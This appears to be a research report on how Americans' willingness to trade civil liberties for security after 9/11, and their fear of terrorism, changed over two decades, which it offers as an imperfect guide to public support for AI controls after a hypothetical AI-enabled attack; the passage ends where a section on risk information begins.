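# How long Americans accepted less liberty for more security after 9/11, and what that suggests about support for AI controls

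## What were Americans asked to accept after 9/11, and how did pollsters measure their willingness?

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda terrorists hijacked four airliners and attacked the World Trade Center in New York and the Pentagon outside Washington, killing nearly 3,000 people. Within ten weeks, President George W. Bush had signed two major security laws and secretly authorised a programme of surveillance without warrants. These measures affected civil liberties, which are freedoms protected from government interference, such as speech, privacy and freedom from unreasonable search or detention. Within days of the attacks, pollsters began asking whether people would accept limits on these freedoms, and they repeated some of the questions for two decades. The answers show how much liberty a frightened public was willing to give up and how soon it changed its mind. They are also an imperfect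 guide to how long the public might support strict controls on AI if someone used AI to kill many people.

### The new powers

The first measure was a secret programme that Bush authorised on 4 October 2001, 23 days after the attacks. It let the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, monitor calls between people in the United States and suspected terrorists abroad without going to a court. The NSA Inspector General's later review of the agency's part in the programme covered the period from that day to 17 January 2007. The public did not learn of the programme until December 2005, more than four years after it began. In 2009, the inspectors general of five agencies concluded that it had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *IGs' Report on President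 Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), from Speaker Emerita Pelosi's office.

The USA PATRIOT Act became law on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks (govinfo, *Public Law 107-56*, 2001). The House passed it by 357 votes to 66 one day after its introduction, and the Senate passed it by 98 to 1 (Causes, *The PATRIOT Act Was Signed Into Law On This Date*). At the signing, Bush said that investigators could now monitor email, internet and mobile phone traffic under rules first written for older telephones (White House, *President Signs Anti-Terrorism Bill*, 2001). He said the law also made a single search warrant valid in every federal district, let intelligence officers and criminal investigators share information, and gave the government more latitude to deport suspected terrorists and seize their assets. Bush also mourned two postal workers killed that month by letters laced with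 anthrax, a second attack that was already under way when the law took effect.

Airport security changes came last, when Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on 19 November, 69 days after the attacks. Before then, private contractors ran the checkpoints, friends and family could walk a traveller to the gate, and passengers could carry blades of up to four inches, according to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency created by the law. Congress argued for weeks over whether screeners should be federal employees. The law put federal staff in charge of screening within a year at all but five commercial airports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack*.

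Pollsters asked about many measures that Congress never enacted. Gallup's *Terrorism United States*, a page that collects the firm's questions on the subject, shows that on 14 and 15 September 2001 it was already asking about special identity cards for Arabs, including US citizens, about a ban on all carry-on luggage, and about random police searches of people in the street. None of the three became federal law. The NSA programme did exist, but pollsters didn't know to ask about it before December 2005, so earlier answers about the monitoring of phone calls concern a measure that respondents had to imagine.

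### The questions

The broadest question is whether security requires any sacrifice. From 1996 onwards, pollsters working for the Pew Research Center asked whether it would be "necessary for the average person to give up some civil liberties" in order to curb terrorism. A yes is a judgement about what the country needs, and a person may give it with regret. Opinion Dynamics, polling for Fox News, asked about consent: "Would you be willing to give up some of your personal freedom" to reduce the threat? *Public Opinion Data on U.S. Attitudes Toward Government Counterterrorism Efforts* (Corning and Singer, 2008), in which two University of Michigan researchers review more than 100 surveys, includes both wordings. Pollsters had asked both questions before the attacks, which makes these questions more valuable than most of the others.

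A trade-off question makes people choose between protecting liberties and preventing terrorism. Gallup asks whether the government should take "all steps necessary" to prevent more terrorism, "even if it means your basic civil liberties would be violated", or take steps "but not if those steps would violate your basic civil liberties". Interviewers vary the order of the two options. The earliest reading in the table accompanying *Americans Protective of Civil Rights* (Moore 2005) is from 25 to 27 January 2002, four and a half months after the attacks, so the series has no pre-attack figure and may well have missed the peak in support for the first option. Corning and Singer call such questions artificial because they present the conflict as all or nothing, but still use them because, they argue, people do weigh civil rights against other things they value.

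In measure-specific questions, pollsters name one power and ask people whether they favour it. From 19 September 2001, Harris Interactive read respondents a list of powers that included "expanded government monitoring of cell phones and e-mail, to intercept communications". The firm first told them that the powers were for dealing with people suspected of terrorist activity and would also affect civil liberties.

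In another type of question, pollsters ask people to judge what the government has already done. In 2003 and again in 2005, Gallup asked whether the limits that the Patriot Act placed on civil liberties were excessive, about right or too weak. The reference point for these judgments changes as policy and public knowledge of it change, and the answers can seem inconsistent with answers to a trade-off question. In Moore's December 2005 poll, 65% rejected counterterrorism steps that violated basic liberties, but only 34% thought the Patriot Act went too far.

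Pollsters measure two kinds of fear. Personal threat is worry about harm to oneself or one's family. Gallup measures it by asking how worried people are that "you or someone in your family will become a victim of terrorism", a wording given in its *Attack on America*. National threat is concern that the country will be attacked again. Gallup measures it by asking how likely further terrorism in the United States is "over the next several weeks". The answers can differ, since someone in rural Nebraska may expect another attack on New York but feel safe at home.

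Pollsters measure salience, the prominence of an issue in people's minds, by asking, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words. CBS News notes that open-ended answers are harder to interpret than choices from a list, and that some are too idiosyncratic to classify. The ranking is also relative, so terrorism can fall because a recession has begun, even if people think it is as dangerous as before.

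### Sampling error and half samples

A poll that interviews a thousand people to estimate the views of more than 200 million adults will usually miss the true figure by a little, because chance affects who is interviewed. For a poll of 1,005 adults in November 2001, Gallup put this sampling error at no more than 3 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. This means that about 95 of every 100 such samples would give a result within 3 points of what a survey of all adults would have found. For results near 50%, the margin is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of people interviewed, which gives about 3 points for 1,000 people and 4.5 for 500.

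The smaller number matters because pollsters often split their respondents at random into two half samples and ask each half different questions. In Moore's December 2005 poll, 522 people got the trade-off question and the other 481 got the Patriot Act question, with a margin of error of 5 points for each. The margin on the change between two polls is about 1.4 times the margin on either one, because both contain error. A shift of 3 points between two half-sample readings is therefore no evidence that anyone changed their mind.

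These margins of error account only for chance in who was sampled. Many people refuse to take part, and if their views differ from those of the people who respond, a larger sample does not correct the bias. Corning and Singer cite an average response rate of 22% for 20 national media surveys. They suspect that the people most protective of their privacy are the most likely to refuse, in which case the polls somewhat understate concern about privacy. The evidence they had was fairly reassuring. When Pew compared a survey with a 25% response rate to a more rigorous one that reached 50%, the results differed significantly on 7 of 84 items.

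### What a few words can do

Pollsters can also use random splitting to test how a question's wording affects the answers. In July 2013, a month after leaks about NSA surveillance, Pew asked 2,002 adults whether they would favour or oppose the government collecting data on communications. The questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *July 11-14 and 18-21, 2013 Omnibus surveys* (2013) shows 16 versions of the question. Each version mentioned either phone calls or e-mail, and said the government would collect either only metadata (the date, time and numbers or addresses) or the content. The phrases "with court approval" and "as part of anti-terrorism efforts" were each independently included or left out. Because people were assigned a version at random, any large gap between the groups must come from the wording.

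In Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013), support for a government data collection programme depended on how the question described it. Mentioning court approval raised support by 12 points, and mentioning terrorism raised it by 9. Collecting metadata drew more support than collecting content, but it made no difference whether the programme covered phone calls or e-mail. Among Americans surveyed in the same fortnight, support ranged from 16% for the least favourable description to 41% for the most favourable. The tense of the verb may also matter. Every version described something the government might do, and more people opposed each one than favoured it. In a separate Pew survey about the collection already under way, 50% approved and 44% disapproved.

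The word "your" had a similar effect in an earlier test. In August 2002, Pew asked half of a sample about letting the government monitor "your personal telephone calls and e-mails" and asked the other half the same question without "your". Support was 22% with the word and 33% without it. Corning and Singer report a gap of about the same size when Pew repeated the test in December 2006.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove draws a harsher conclusion about surveillance polls in TeachPrivacy's *NSA Surveillance*. He writes that he would say yes himself if asked whether the government should be allowed to read e-mails and listen to calls to fight terrorism, because the US Constitution permits such searches with a warrant. A question that omits the warrant therefore cannot distinguish people who accept court-supervised wiretaps from people who would let the government bypass the courts. He compares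 a Rasmussen poll that mentioned no court, in which 64% would let the NSA intercept calls between suspects abroad and people in the United States, with a Gallup poll that specified the lack of a court order, in which 50% thought the wiretapping was right. The comparison is loose because the two polls used different wording throughout, and Gallup's question named the Bush administration, which could have put off Democrats whatever they thought of warrants. But Pew's experiment, which changed only the one phrase, supports his conclusion.

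### Why the polls do not form a single curve

If one wording draws 16% support and another draws 41% at the same time, comparing an earlier poll that used the first with a later poll that used the second would show a surge in support that never happened. In real comparisons, the effect of wording is usually harder to isolate. Polls found 51% in favour of NSA surveillance in 2006 and 56% in June 2013, but the questions differed. Washington Monthly's *Changing attitudes in how we think about surveillance* (2013) points out that the earlier question described listening "without court approval" to people suspected of involvement in terrorism, while the later one described "secret court orders" covering millions of Americans. Mentioning a court should raise support and covering more people should lower it, so nobody can tell how much opinion itself changed. Gallup found only 37% approval that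 same week in June 2013, a difference that the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans oppose, Democrats support NSA surveillance, poll says* (2013) attributed largely to wording.

A poll series can look continuous even when its wording or pollster has changed. For years, ABC News asked whether it was more important for the FBI to investigate threats or to stay out of people's privacy, but in January 2006 it replaced "FBI" with "federal government". In Corning and Singer's chart of Gallup's trade-off question, two readings come from a different pollster, Quinnipiac University, and both show unusually low support for civil liberties. Corning and Singer think the dips are real, since each followed news of an attack or a plot, but the change of pollster leaves some doubt. They also found no suitable polls from the days after the Bali bombing of 2002 or the Madrid bombings of 2004. The most reliable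 evidence of change comes from one pollster asking the same question in the same words. Readers can still compare how fast different series fell, but not their levels.

### Baseline, floor and half-life

This report uses four terms to describe how quickly support falls. The baseline is the level of support before a shock. The floor is the level at which support settles afterwards, which may be above the baseline. On Opinion Dynamics' question about personal freedom, for example, the baseline was 33% in May 2001, and the lowest reading after 9/11, up to May 2006, was 54%. Excess support is the support above the floor at a given time, and its half-life is the time it takes to fall by half.

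Suppose support for a measure is 30% before an attack, jumps to 70% afterward and eventually settles at 50%. The excess at the peak is 20 points, measured from that final level. If support has dropped to 60% after six months, half of the excess has gone, so the half-life is six months. With the same half-life, support would be 55% after a year.

The result depends heavily on the floor, which can be identified only from later polls. If support in this example had been falling toward 40%, the excess at the peak would have been 30 points, the first six months would have removed only a third of it, and the half-life would be about ten months. An analyst who stops collecting polls too early and mistakes a pause in the decline for the floor will conclude that opinion recovered faster than it did.

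## How much liberty were Americans ready to give up in the first four months?

For Pew Research Center's *American Psyche Reeling From Terror Attacks* (2001), interviewers asked 868 adults from a national sample about six measures to curb terrorism. The questions were asked from 14 to 17 September, and the margin of error was 4 points. Seven in ten favoured requiring all citizens to carry a national identity card at all times and show it to a police officer on request. Two-thirds favoured letting the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) assassinate suspected enemies overseas, and the same share favoured letting it hire criminals to pursue suspected terrorists there.

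None of the other three measures had majority support. Only 40% would let the government monitor their credit card purchases, and 26% would let it monitor their personal telephone calls and e-mails. Respondents opposed internment camps for legal immigrants from unfriendly countries in times of tension or crisis by 57% to 29%, with 14% having no opinion. Such camps would have resembled the confinement of Japanese Americans during the Second World War.

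Pew Research Center has published two figures for opposition to the monitoring of calls and e-mails. *Two Decades Later, the Enduring Legacy of 9/11* (2021) reports 77%. The results Pew released on 19 September 2001 show 70% opposed, 26% in favour and 4% undecided. The 70% figure is safer to use because it comes with the exact question wording and a full set of answers that adds up to 100%.

Gallup found similar limits that week. A third of respondents wanted to make it easier for the authorities to read mail or e-mail, or to tap phones without a person's knowledge. 29% would let police stop people at random in the street and search their possessions. But a slight majority favoured a ban on all carry-on luggage, including purses and computers, while 47% opposed it.

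Even in the week of the attacks, many Americans worried that new laws would restrict liberties too much. In Pew's poll, 55% thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties. But when Pew asked which worried them more, 39% said that the government would fail to pass strong new laws, and 34% said that it would pass laws that restricted liberties excessively. The Los Angeles Times had asked the same question in 1995, after a domestic terrorist bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City, and 40% chose the first answer and 44% the second. The far deadlier attacks of 2001 had therefore reduced the fear of excessive restrictions by about 10 points.

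### The National Civil Liberties Survey

In their survey, Darren Davis and Brian Silver, political scientists at Michigan State University, spelled out what people stood to lose. On detention, for example, respondents chose between saying that the authorities should indefinitely hold noncitizens suspected of belonging to a terrorist organisation and saying that nobody should spend long in custody without a formal charge. Davis explains in *A Climate of Threat and Vulnerability* that he made the trade-off explicit because politicians and the media had already framed the issue that way. Like other trade-off questions, the survey questions offered no middle position.

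The interviewers telephoned randomly generated numbers across the country and reached 1,448 people between 15 November 2001 and 14 January 2002, nine to eighteen weeks after the attacks. They interviewed extra African Americans and Latinos to make the results for each group more reliable, and the researchers then weighted the answers to restore the national proportions. (The university's press release gave the sample as 1,488, but The State News (2002), the campus newspaper, reported 1,448.) The interviewers completed about 52% of the interviews they attempted, well above the average that Corning and Singer cite for media polls, although the two figures may have been calculated differently.

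Davis and Silver meant this wave to be a baseline for measuring the public's reaction to any further attack. When none came, they went back to many of the same people in 2003 and 2004 to see how their views had changed. Silver also saw an advantage in starting late, pointing out in Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) that the polls taken straight after 11 September had missed the effect of the anthrax scares in October.

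| What respondents had to weigh against civil liberties | Chose security (%) | Chose liberties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Security in general | 45 | 55 |
| Making it a crime to belong to a terrorist organisation | 72 | 28 |
| Barring teachers from criticising anti-terrorism policy in class | 62 | 38 |
| A national identity card | 54 | 46 |
| Indefinite detention of noncitizens suspected of belonging to a terrorist organisation | 49 | 51 |
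| Monitoring telephone and e-mail conversations | 35 | 65 |
| Searching suspected terrorists' property without a warrant | 25 | 75 |
| Racial profiling | 18 | 82 |
| Investigating non-violent protesters | 10 | 90 |

The 55% who put liberties first in general are a majority even allowing for the sampling error of 2.7 points, but the split on detention is a statistical tie. Support for security ranged from 10% to 72% depending on the measure, so the general question is a poor guide to what people would accept in a particular case. The 72% chose the security side on whether belonging to a terrorist organisation should be a crime, an item Davis labels "guilt by association". That label makes the answer sound harsher than it may have been, because so soon after the attacks many respondents probably thought joining such a group was wrong in itself.

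Most people seem to have judged each measure separately. Fewer than 1% chose security on every item and 8% chose liberties on every item, while 61% chose liberties on at least five. Answers to different items were also only weakly related. The strongest correlation, between searches and wiretapping, was 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

In April 2002 the university announced that the survey had found most Americans unwilling to give up civil liberties, even though 84% were concerned about another attack. Davis and Silver (2004), in *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, concluded from the same survey that a large threat could induce "a substantial willingness to give up rights". The results in the table fit both descriptions, but they can't show how far opinion had moved, because nobody had asked these questions in this form before the attacks.

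The answers may also differ from what people privately thought. Davis argues that it took courage to disagree openly that autumn, because critics of the government risked seeming unpatriotic, and that people who stayed silent did not necessarily agree. If respondents felt that pressure on the telephone, the survey overstates support for security. But people also like to present themselves as believers in constitutional rights, which would have the opposite effect, and the survey does not show which effect was larger.

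### Race and age

Davis and Silver scored each person by the percentage of specific questions on which they chose liberty over security. African Americans averaged 67%, whites 58% and Latinos 54%. When Davis and Silver held education, age, ideology, fear of terrorism and trust in government constant, African Americans still scored about 8 points higher than whites. They suggest that this may reflect African Americans' long commitment to the struggle for rights. The gap between whites and Latinos is less certain, because the survey included about 150 Latinos, all interviewed in English.

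The size of the racial gap varied by measure. Based on counts of each group's answers, 59% of African Americans thought membership of a terrorist organisation should be a crime, compared with 73% of whites. On indefinite detention, the figures were 37% for African Americans, 49% for whites and 59% for Latinos.

Age made a difference mainly among the youngest and oldest respondents. People aged 18 to 24 chose liberties 69% of the time and people aged 60 or over did so 51% of the time, while the age groups in between averaged 58% to 61%. Pew Research Center's *American Psyche Reeling From Terror Attacks* shows a similar pattern for September. Adults under 30 were the only group to disagree that giving up some liberties would be necessary, by 50% to 40%. College graduates were also more worried about restrictions than people who had only finished high school.

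### How firm were the answers?

Davis treated a first answer as an "opening bid", made before people had considered its full consequences. To test this, the interviewers followed three of the questions with an objection to the person's answer. For example, they asked people who accepted indefinite detention to suppose that innocent people could be locked up for a very long time, and people who rejected it to suppose that detention would prevent other crimes. The researchers recorded whether the objection moved the person towards security, towards liberties or not at all.

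| First answer | Objection | Towards security (%) | No change (%) | Towards liberties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept indefinite detention | Innocent people could spend a very long time in custody without charge | 17 | 41 | 42 |
| Reject indefinite detention | Detention would prevent other crimes | 43 | 34 | 23 |
| Make membership of a terrorist organisation a crime | People would be guilty by association, without having committed a crime | 37 | 48 | 15 |
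| Do not make membership a crime | These people actually support terrorist activities | 55 | 31 | 14 |
| Accept racial profiling | It leads to unequal treatment | 12 | 49 | 39 |
| Reject racial profiling | People from certain backgrounds really are more likely to commit crimes | 14 | 70 | 15 |

The published totals for people who accepted profiling show 39% moving towards security and 12% towards liberties, but the breakdowns of the same people by ideology, race and fear of terrorism all show the reverse. The two columns appear to be swapped in the totals, so the table above follows the breakdowns.

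These percentages are upper limits on how many people changed sides, because a person could soften on detention and still favour it. The limits are still high for detention, where more than four in ten people on each side moved towards the other view in response to a single sentence. Opponents of profiling were much firmer, and seven in ten did not move at all.

Among people who wanted to make membership a crime, 37% moved further towards security after hearing the objection that this meant guilt by association, and only 15% moved the other way. Opponents were much more easily swayed, but they had heard a stronger objection. They were asked to suppose that the people in question really were supporting terrorism, which removed the doubt about guilt that had made the question difficult.

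The counts behind the table give an idea of how far public debate could have shifted the totals. Among the roughly 1,370 people in the detention experiment, 47% initially accepted the measure. If everyone who gave ground after hearing an objection had switched sides, support would have been 51%. If only the opponents had heard an objection, and all those who gave ground had switched, support would have reached 70%. If only the supporters had heard one, it would have fallen to 28%. The same arithmetic gives a range of 60% to 87% for making membership a crime and 10% to 28% for profiling. These are extreme cases, but they show that opinion on detention could have gone either way, while the majorities for making membership a crime and against profiling were secure.

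Almost everyone in the survey heard an objection, so the experiment had no comparison group of people who simply answered the same question again. This affects all of these figures, because some respondents would have wavered without any new argument, and others may have conceded a point to be polite.

### Did people accept only what others would pay for?

On a cynical reading, these polls show that Americans were more willing to give up other people's liberty than their own, and much of the evidence fits. The measures that won two-thirds support in September included killings and the hiring of criminals overseas, while the least popular measure was monitoring the respondent's own calls and e-mails. Most people, few of whom were teachers, would also have restricted what teachers could say in class.

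In Pew Research Center's August 2002 test, using the word "your" lowered support for monitoring calls and e-mails by 11 points, and support for monitoring credit card purchases from 43% to 32%. People were clearly less willing to accept monitoring of themselves, but that cannot account for most of the resistance to surveillance, because most people objected to the government listening to anyone. Adding 11 points to the 26% who accepted monitoring of their own calls in September 2001 gives 37%, close to the 33% that Gallup found that week with a question that did not mention the respondent.

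Identity cards are harder to fit into the cynical account, because they would have affected every citizen and yet were the most popular of Pew's six measures. In the August 2002 test, changing the question from "all citizens" to "you" made no difference. The ban on carry-on luggage would have inconvenienced every air passenger, including the respondents who supported it. People may have minded these two measures less because both were visible and applied to everybody, and neither gave the government access to private conversations.

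Measures aimed at minorities also lacked the strong support in the polls that self-interest would predict. Respondents rejected internment by two to one, although it would not have affected most of them. Racial profiling was unlikely to affect white respondents, but about 81% of them opposed it, compared with 94% of African Americans. Silver said in Michigan State University's release that the opposition was much higher than he and Davis had expected. Latinos were more willing than whites to accept the indefinite detention of noncitizens, although their communities included many more immigrants. That is the opposite of what self-interest would predict, but the sample included so few Latinos that the result is only suggestive.

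Support for measures that singled people out by appearance seems to have depended at least as much on what would be done to those people as on who they were. In the National Civil Liberties Survey, 18% accepted police stopping or detaining people because of their race or ethnicity. In August 2002, 59% told Pew that airport staff should be allowed to do extra checks on passengers who appeared to be of Middle Eastern descent. The questions also differed in date and format, so the 41-point gap can't be attributed to any one cause.

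## How fast did fear of terrorism fade?

Americans were unusually afraid when they answered the first questions about detention, wiretaps and identity cards. Their worry about their own families faded faster than their expectation of another attack. By early November 2001, they were hardly more worried about their families than they would be ten or twenty years later, but three in four still expected another attack within weeks.

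### Worry about oneself and one's family

On the night of 11 September, 58% of adults were at least somewhat worried that terrorists would harm them or a family member. In Gallup's (2026) trend, the share fell to 51% three days later and 49% after ten days. It then rose to a record 59% on 5 and 6 October, before dropping to 43% within about two weeks and 35% in late November.

Worry has averaged 40% across the 38 readings from 2002 to August 2026. The readings range from 28% to 51%, and 27 of them lie between 35% and 45%. If 40% is the baseline, worry at the October peak was 19 points above it, and half of that excess disappeared in about nine days. Gallup changed its wording during the decline, asking about "a terrorist attack" until 21 October and about "terrorism" from 2 November. The new wording can't explain the 16-point fall before the change, but it may have contributed to the smaller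 drop afterwards.

Most of the decline was in acute fear. Over seven weeks, the share who were very worried fell from 24% to 8%, while the share who were somewhat worried fell from 35% to 27%.

It is harder to say whether worry returned to normal, because the baseline is uncertain. Only 24% were worried in April 2000, the last reading before the attacks, which would put the floor 16 points above the baseline. But that figure comes from half a sample, and Gallup had found 39% in July 1996 with the same wording. Three other polls from the 1990s, in which interviewers mentioned the Oklahoma City bombing, found between 32% and 42%. The attacks may therefore have returned worry to an earlier level, from which it had fallen by 2000.

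In the week of the attacks, 43% of people said they were less willing to fly, according to the trends in Gallup's *Terrorism*. That fell to 33% by March 2002 and 24% by 2011. But more people said they were reluctant to attend events with thousands of people in June 2017 (38%) than in September 2001 (30%), perhaps because of mass shootings as well as terrorism.

In August 2026, the latest reading, 37% of Americans were personally worried about terrorism. Memory of 2001 can't fully explain this. Gallup's *Majority in U.S. Still Say 9/11 Permanently Altered How People Live* (2026) puts worry at 28% among people aged 18 to 29, who were small children or not yet born in 2001, and at 44% among those aged 65 and older.

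### Expecting another attack

Americans' sense of a threat to the country peaked later and took much longer to fade than their personal worry. The table shows polls in which Gallup asked both how worried people were personally and how likely they thought terrorism was in the United States "over the next several weeks".

| Date of poll | Worried about self or family (%) | Thought an attack likely within weeks (%) |
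|---|---|---|
| 21–22 September 2001 | 49 | 66 |
| 19–21 October 2001 | 43 | 85 |
| 2–4 November 2001 | 39 | 74 |
| 2–4 September 2002 | 38 | 60 |
| 18–20 July 2003 | 30 | 40 |
| 16–19 June 2005 | 38 | 35 |
| 11–14 June 2007 | 44 | 40 |
| 11–14 August 2011 | 36 | 38 |
| 2–7 June 2015 | 49 | 45 |
| 8–9 December 2015 | 51 | 67 |
| 7–11 June 2017 | 42 | 60 |

In late October 2001, the share of Americans expecting an attack was at its highest, while personal worry was already close to its lowest level. Many people evidently thought terrorists would strike again but hit somebody else. In quiet periods between 2005 and 2011, the share expecting an attack settled at just under 40%. It had fallen halfway from its October peak to that level by mid-December 2001, when it stood at 62%. It took until July 2003 to fall the rest of the way, with several reversals.

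The political scientist John Mueller and Mark Stewart reviewed these and many other polls in a 2018 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and described two patterns. On some questions, concern soared after 9/11, dropped within months and then stayed level, while on others it never dropped. Their main example of the second pattern is whether people thought an attack "causing large numbers of American lives to be lost" was likely in the near future. More than 70% thought so just after 9/11, and about as many did in late 2013. Mueller's *Public opinion as a driver of the national security state* (2023) reports the same level in 2017.

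Personal worry fits the first pattern well. Mueller and Stewart also put the question about an attack in the next several weeks in this pattern, but it fits poorly, because the share of people expecting one fell another 27 points between December 2001 and June 2005. The time horizon may explain why answers to this question changed differently from answers to the one about mass casualties. Every month without an attack is evidence against one in the next several weeks. A prediction about "the near future" is much harder to disprove, so people could keep agreeing with it for years without ignoring events.

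Answers to other questions that set no time frame also changed slowly. Gallup found that 82% of Americans called international terrorism a critical threat to the country in February 2004, and 71% did in February 2024. The share who worried a great deal about terrorism was 49% in March 2002, 31% in March 2020 and 43% in March 2024. The Washington Examiner's *Twenty-five years later, polls show what Sept. 11 changed* (2026) puts that share at 40% in 2025, compared with 60% who worried as much about the economy.

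### Three waves of the National Civil Liberties Survey

Davis and Silver asked about six specific fears in each wave of their survey. The second wave ran from January to May 2003 and the third from July to November 2004. Both included some of the original respondents and a larger number of new ones. The table shows the percentage of respondents who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Concern | 2001–02, everyone | 2003, re-interviewed | 2003, new | 2004, re-interviewed | 2004, new |
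|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another attack on the US | 85 | 84 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Flying | 49 | 58 | 48 | 40 | 48 |
| Opening mail | 33 | 17 | 27 | 9 | 21 |
| Safety of food and water | 46 | 43 | 52 | 41 | 49 |
| Being in tall buildings | 37 | 35 | 41 | 29 | 38 |
| Being in stadiums or crowds | 42 | 48 | 52 | 42 | 45 |

Among the new respondents, only two concerns were clearly lower in 2004 than in 2001. Fear of opening mail fell by 12 points as time passed since the anthrax letters, and concern about another attack fell by 6. The other four figures were within 3 points of their 2001 levels. The re-interviewed people were less worried in 2004 than the original sample had been about flying, mail, food and tall buildings, but only 679 of the roughly 1,450 original respondents took part in 2003, and only 349 in 2004. If anxious people were more likely to drop out, the remaining group would look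 calmer even if nobody had changed, so the new respondents offer a fairer comparison.

Many individuals became more or less concerned even though the overall level of concern changed little. Of the people who were very concerned about another attack in the first wave, 62% were still very concerned in 2003, and almost all the others had become somewhat concerned. Of those who had been somewhat concerned, 24% became very concerned. About 87 people stopped being very concerned, while about 82 went from somewhat to very concerned. Poll results can therefore stay flat while many people calm down and many others become more afraid.

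### War, bombings and the death of bin Laden

The invasion of Iraq began on 20 March 2003, during Davis and Silver's second wave. In early February, Gallup found that 66% of Americans thought an attack at home was likely within weeks, and two days after the invasion began, 73% did. Mueller and Stewart attribute the peak to fear that the Iraqi president, Saddam Hussein, would retaliate with terrorism around the world. The figure fell to 57% by late May and 40% by July.

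Personal worry rose and fell at different times. It jumped to 48% in early February, six weeks before the war, but fell back to 36% within ten days and hardly changed when the fighting started. Saddam's capture in December 2003 seems to have lowered it from 37% to 28%, its lowest level since the attacks. By the second week of February 2004 it was back at 40%.

The London bombings of 7 July 2005 had a longer-lasting effect. The share of Americans expecting an attack at home rose from 35% in June to 57% in late July, and was still 49% in January 2006. It did not fall to 40% until June 2007, although other events in those two years may have kept it high. Personal worry rose by 9 points after the bombings, to 47%, but about two-thirds of that increase had disappeared by December.

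When US forces killed al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, in May 2011, the public became more confident that the government could prevent attacks. Yet 62% told Gallup on 2 May that terrorism was likely in the next several weeks, up from 39% in November 2009, when it had last asked. Many presumably expected revenge. The figure fell to 38% by mid-August, less than fifteen weeks later. Mueller and Stewart point out that the gain in confidence did not last either.

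The effect of the Paris attacks of November 2015 is harder to isolate because a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, also took place between Gallup's June and December polls. Expectation of an attack rose 22 points between the two polls, while personal worry rose only 2. Personal worry was already at 49% in June, after a year in which the Islamic State (ISIS) had seized territory in the Middle East and beheaded American hostages. The next poll, in June 2017, came within weeks of attacks in Manchester and London, so we can't tell from its 60% figure for national threat how long the effect of Paris lasted.

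In most of these cases, attacks and wars changed people's fear for the country more than their fear for themselves. Except for London, the spikes that pollsters followed closely ended within about four months.

### Salience

The share of Americans who named terrorism as the country's most important problem fell much more completely. Mueller writes that nobody named it the day before the attacks and 46% did the day after. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026) gives a better date for the 46%, October 2001, because the figure comes from Gallup's poll that month. The share has not exceeded 20% since 2002, according to Mueller and Stewart, so it had fallen by more than half within about fifteen months. In June 2009 it was 1%, although 36% still worried about becoming victims of terrorism, as Gallup's *Americans' Worry About Terrorism Nears 5-Year Low* reports. In August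 2026 it was below 1%, practically the same as before the attacks.

Wars and a recession may simply have pushed terrorism down this ranking. Pew Research Center asks people to rate each problem separately, so concern about one doesn't automatically lower the rating of another. The share who called terrorism a very big national problem fell from 53% in 2016 to about four in ten from 2017 to 2019 and a quarter in 2020. The pandemic may have made every older danger look smaller in 2020. Part of the drop was also the end of a spike, because 2016 followed the rise of ISIS and the attacks of late 2015. Personal worry about terrorism fell over much the same period, from 51% in December 2015 to 36% in August 2021.

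Pew Research Center used a third kind of question, asking whether defending the country from terrorism should be a top priority for the president and Congress. In January 2002, 83% said it should, and large majorities continued to say so for years. But respondents can easily call many issues priorities. The question about the most important problem is probably a better guide to political pressure, because it measures what people think of without a reminder. By that standard, the worry that held steady after 2002 was largely dormant, and people reported it when an interviewer raised the subject.

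Mueller and Stewart reject the idea that people answered reflexively, because the percentages rose and fell with events. This is good evidence that respondents meant what they said, but it does not show that they thought much about the danger between interviews.

### A hidden foreign enemy

Americans kept worrying about terrorism even though the danger was small. Mueller and Stewart calculate that an American's annual chance of dying in a terrorist attack in the United States after 2001 was about one in 50 million, compared with one in 8,200 for a car crash. They attribute the lasting worry mainly to the kind of enemy people imagined. Islamist terrorism seemed to be part of a large foreign conspiracy with hidden supporters at home, and no event could convincingly prove that it had ended.

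They support this with comparisons. The United States had 60 to 70 terrorist incidents a year in the 1970s, mostly bombings, but they caused no comparable anxiety. The two authors attribute this to the incidents' domestic origin. After an American bombed Oklahoma City in 1995, the share of Americans personally worried about terrorism fell from 42% to 24% in five years. It was 45% five years after 9/11. Fear of domestic communists, whom many Americans regarded as agents of Moscow, lasted much longer. About 40% considered them a great or very great danger in 1954, and 30% still did in the mid-1970s, by which time the press had stopped writing about them.

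The comparison with Oklahoma City is weaker than it looks. Gallup worded the 1995 and 2000 questions differently, and worry was still at 39% in July 1996. The attacks also differed in more than the nationality of the perpetrators. The anthrax letters and a steady run of arrests and failed plots followed 9/11, and Mueller and Stewart acknowledge that both could have kept fear alive. When Davis asked people in Michigan in 2005 why they were concerned about another attack, 40% gave answers about national security, such as "If it happened once it can happen again", and 22% mentioned the Middle East. These answers are compatible with fear of a hidden enemy, but they also suggest a simpler explanation, that people inferred from one terrible event that another could follow.

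Recent polls don't fit the theory well. When Reuters and Ipsos asked in August 2026 about the biggest threat to the safety of average Americans, 33% chose domestic terrorism and 20% chose foreign terrorism, according to The Standard's *25 years after 9/11 Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign attacks* (2026). In 2013, 21% chose domestic terrorism and 28% chose foreign terrorism. Yet personal worry was only 3 points lower in August 2026 than in April 2013. If the fear had depended on a foreign enemy, worry should have fallen more as attention moved to extremists at home. The foreign conspiracy may explain why fear settled at a high level after 2001, but not why it has lasted.

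### What facts about risk can do

Mueller and Stewart conclude that policymakers can do "little, if anything" to reduce fear of terrorism. The government had spent more than a trillion dollars on domestic security, and Americans did not feel safer. In *Putting Terror in Its Place*, Silverman, Kent and Gelpi (2022) tried the much cheaper approach of telling people how much risk terrorism posed.

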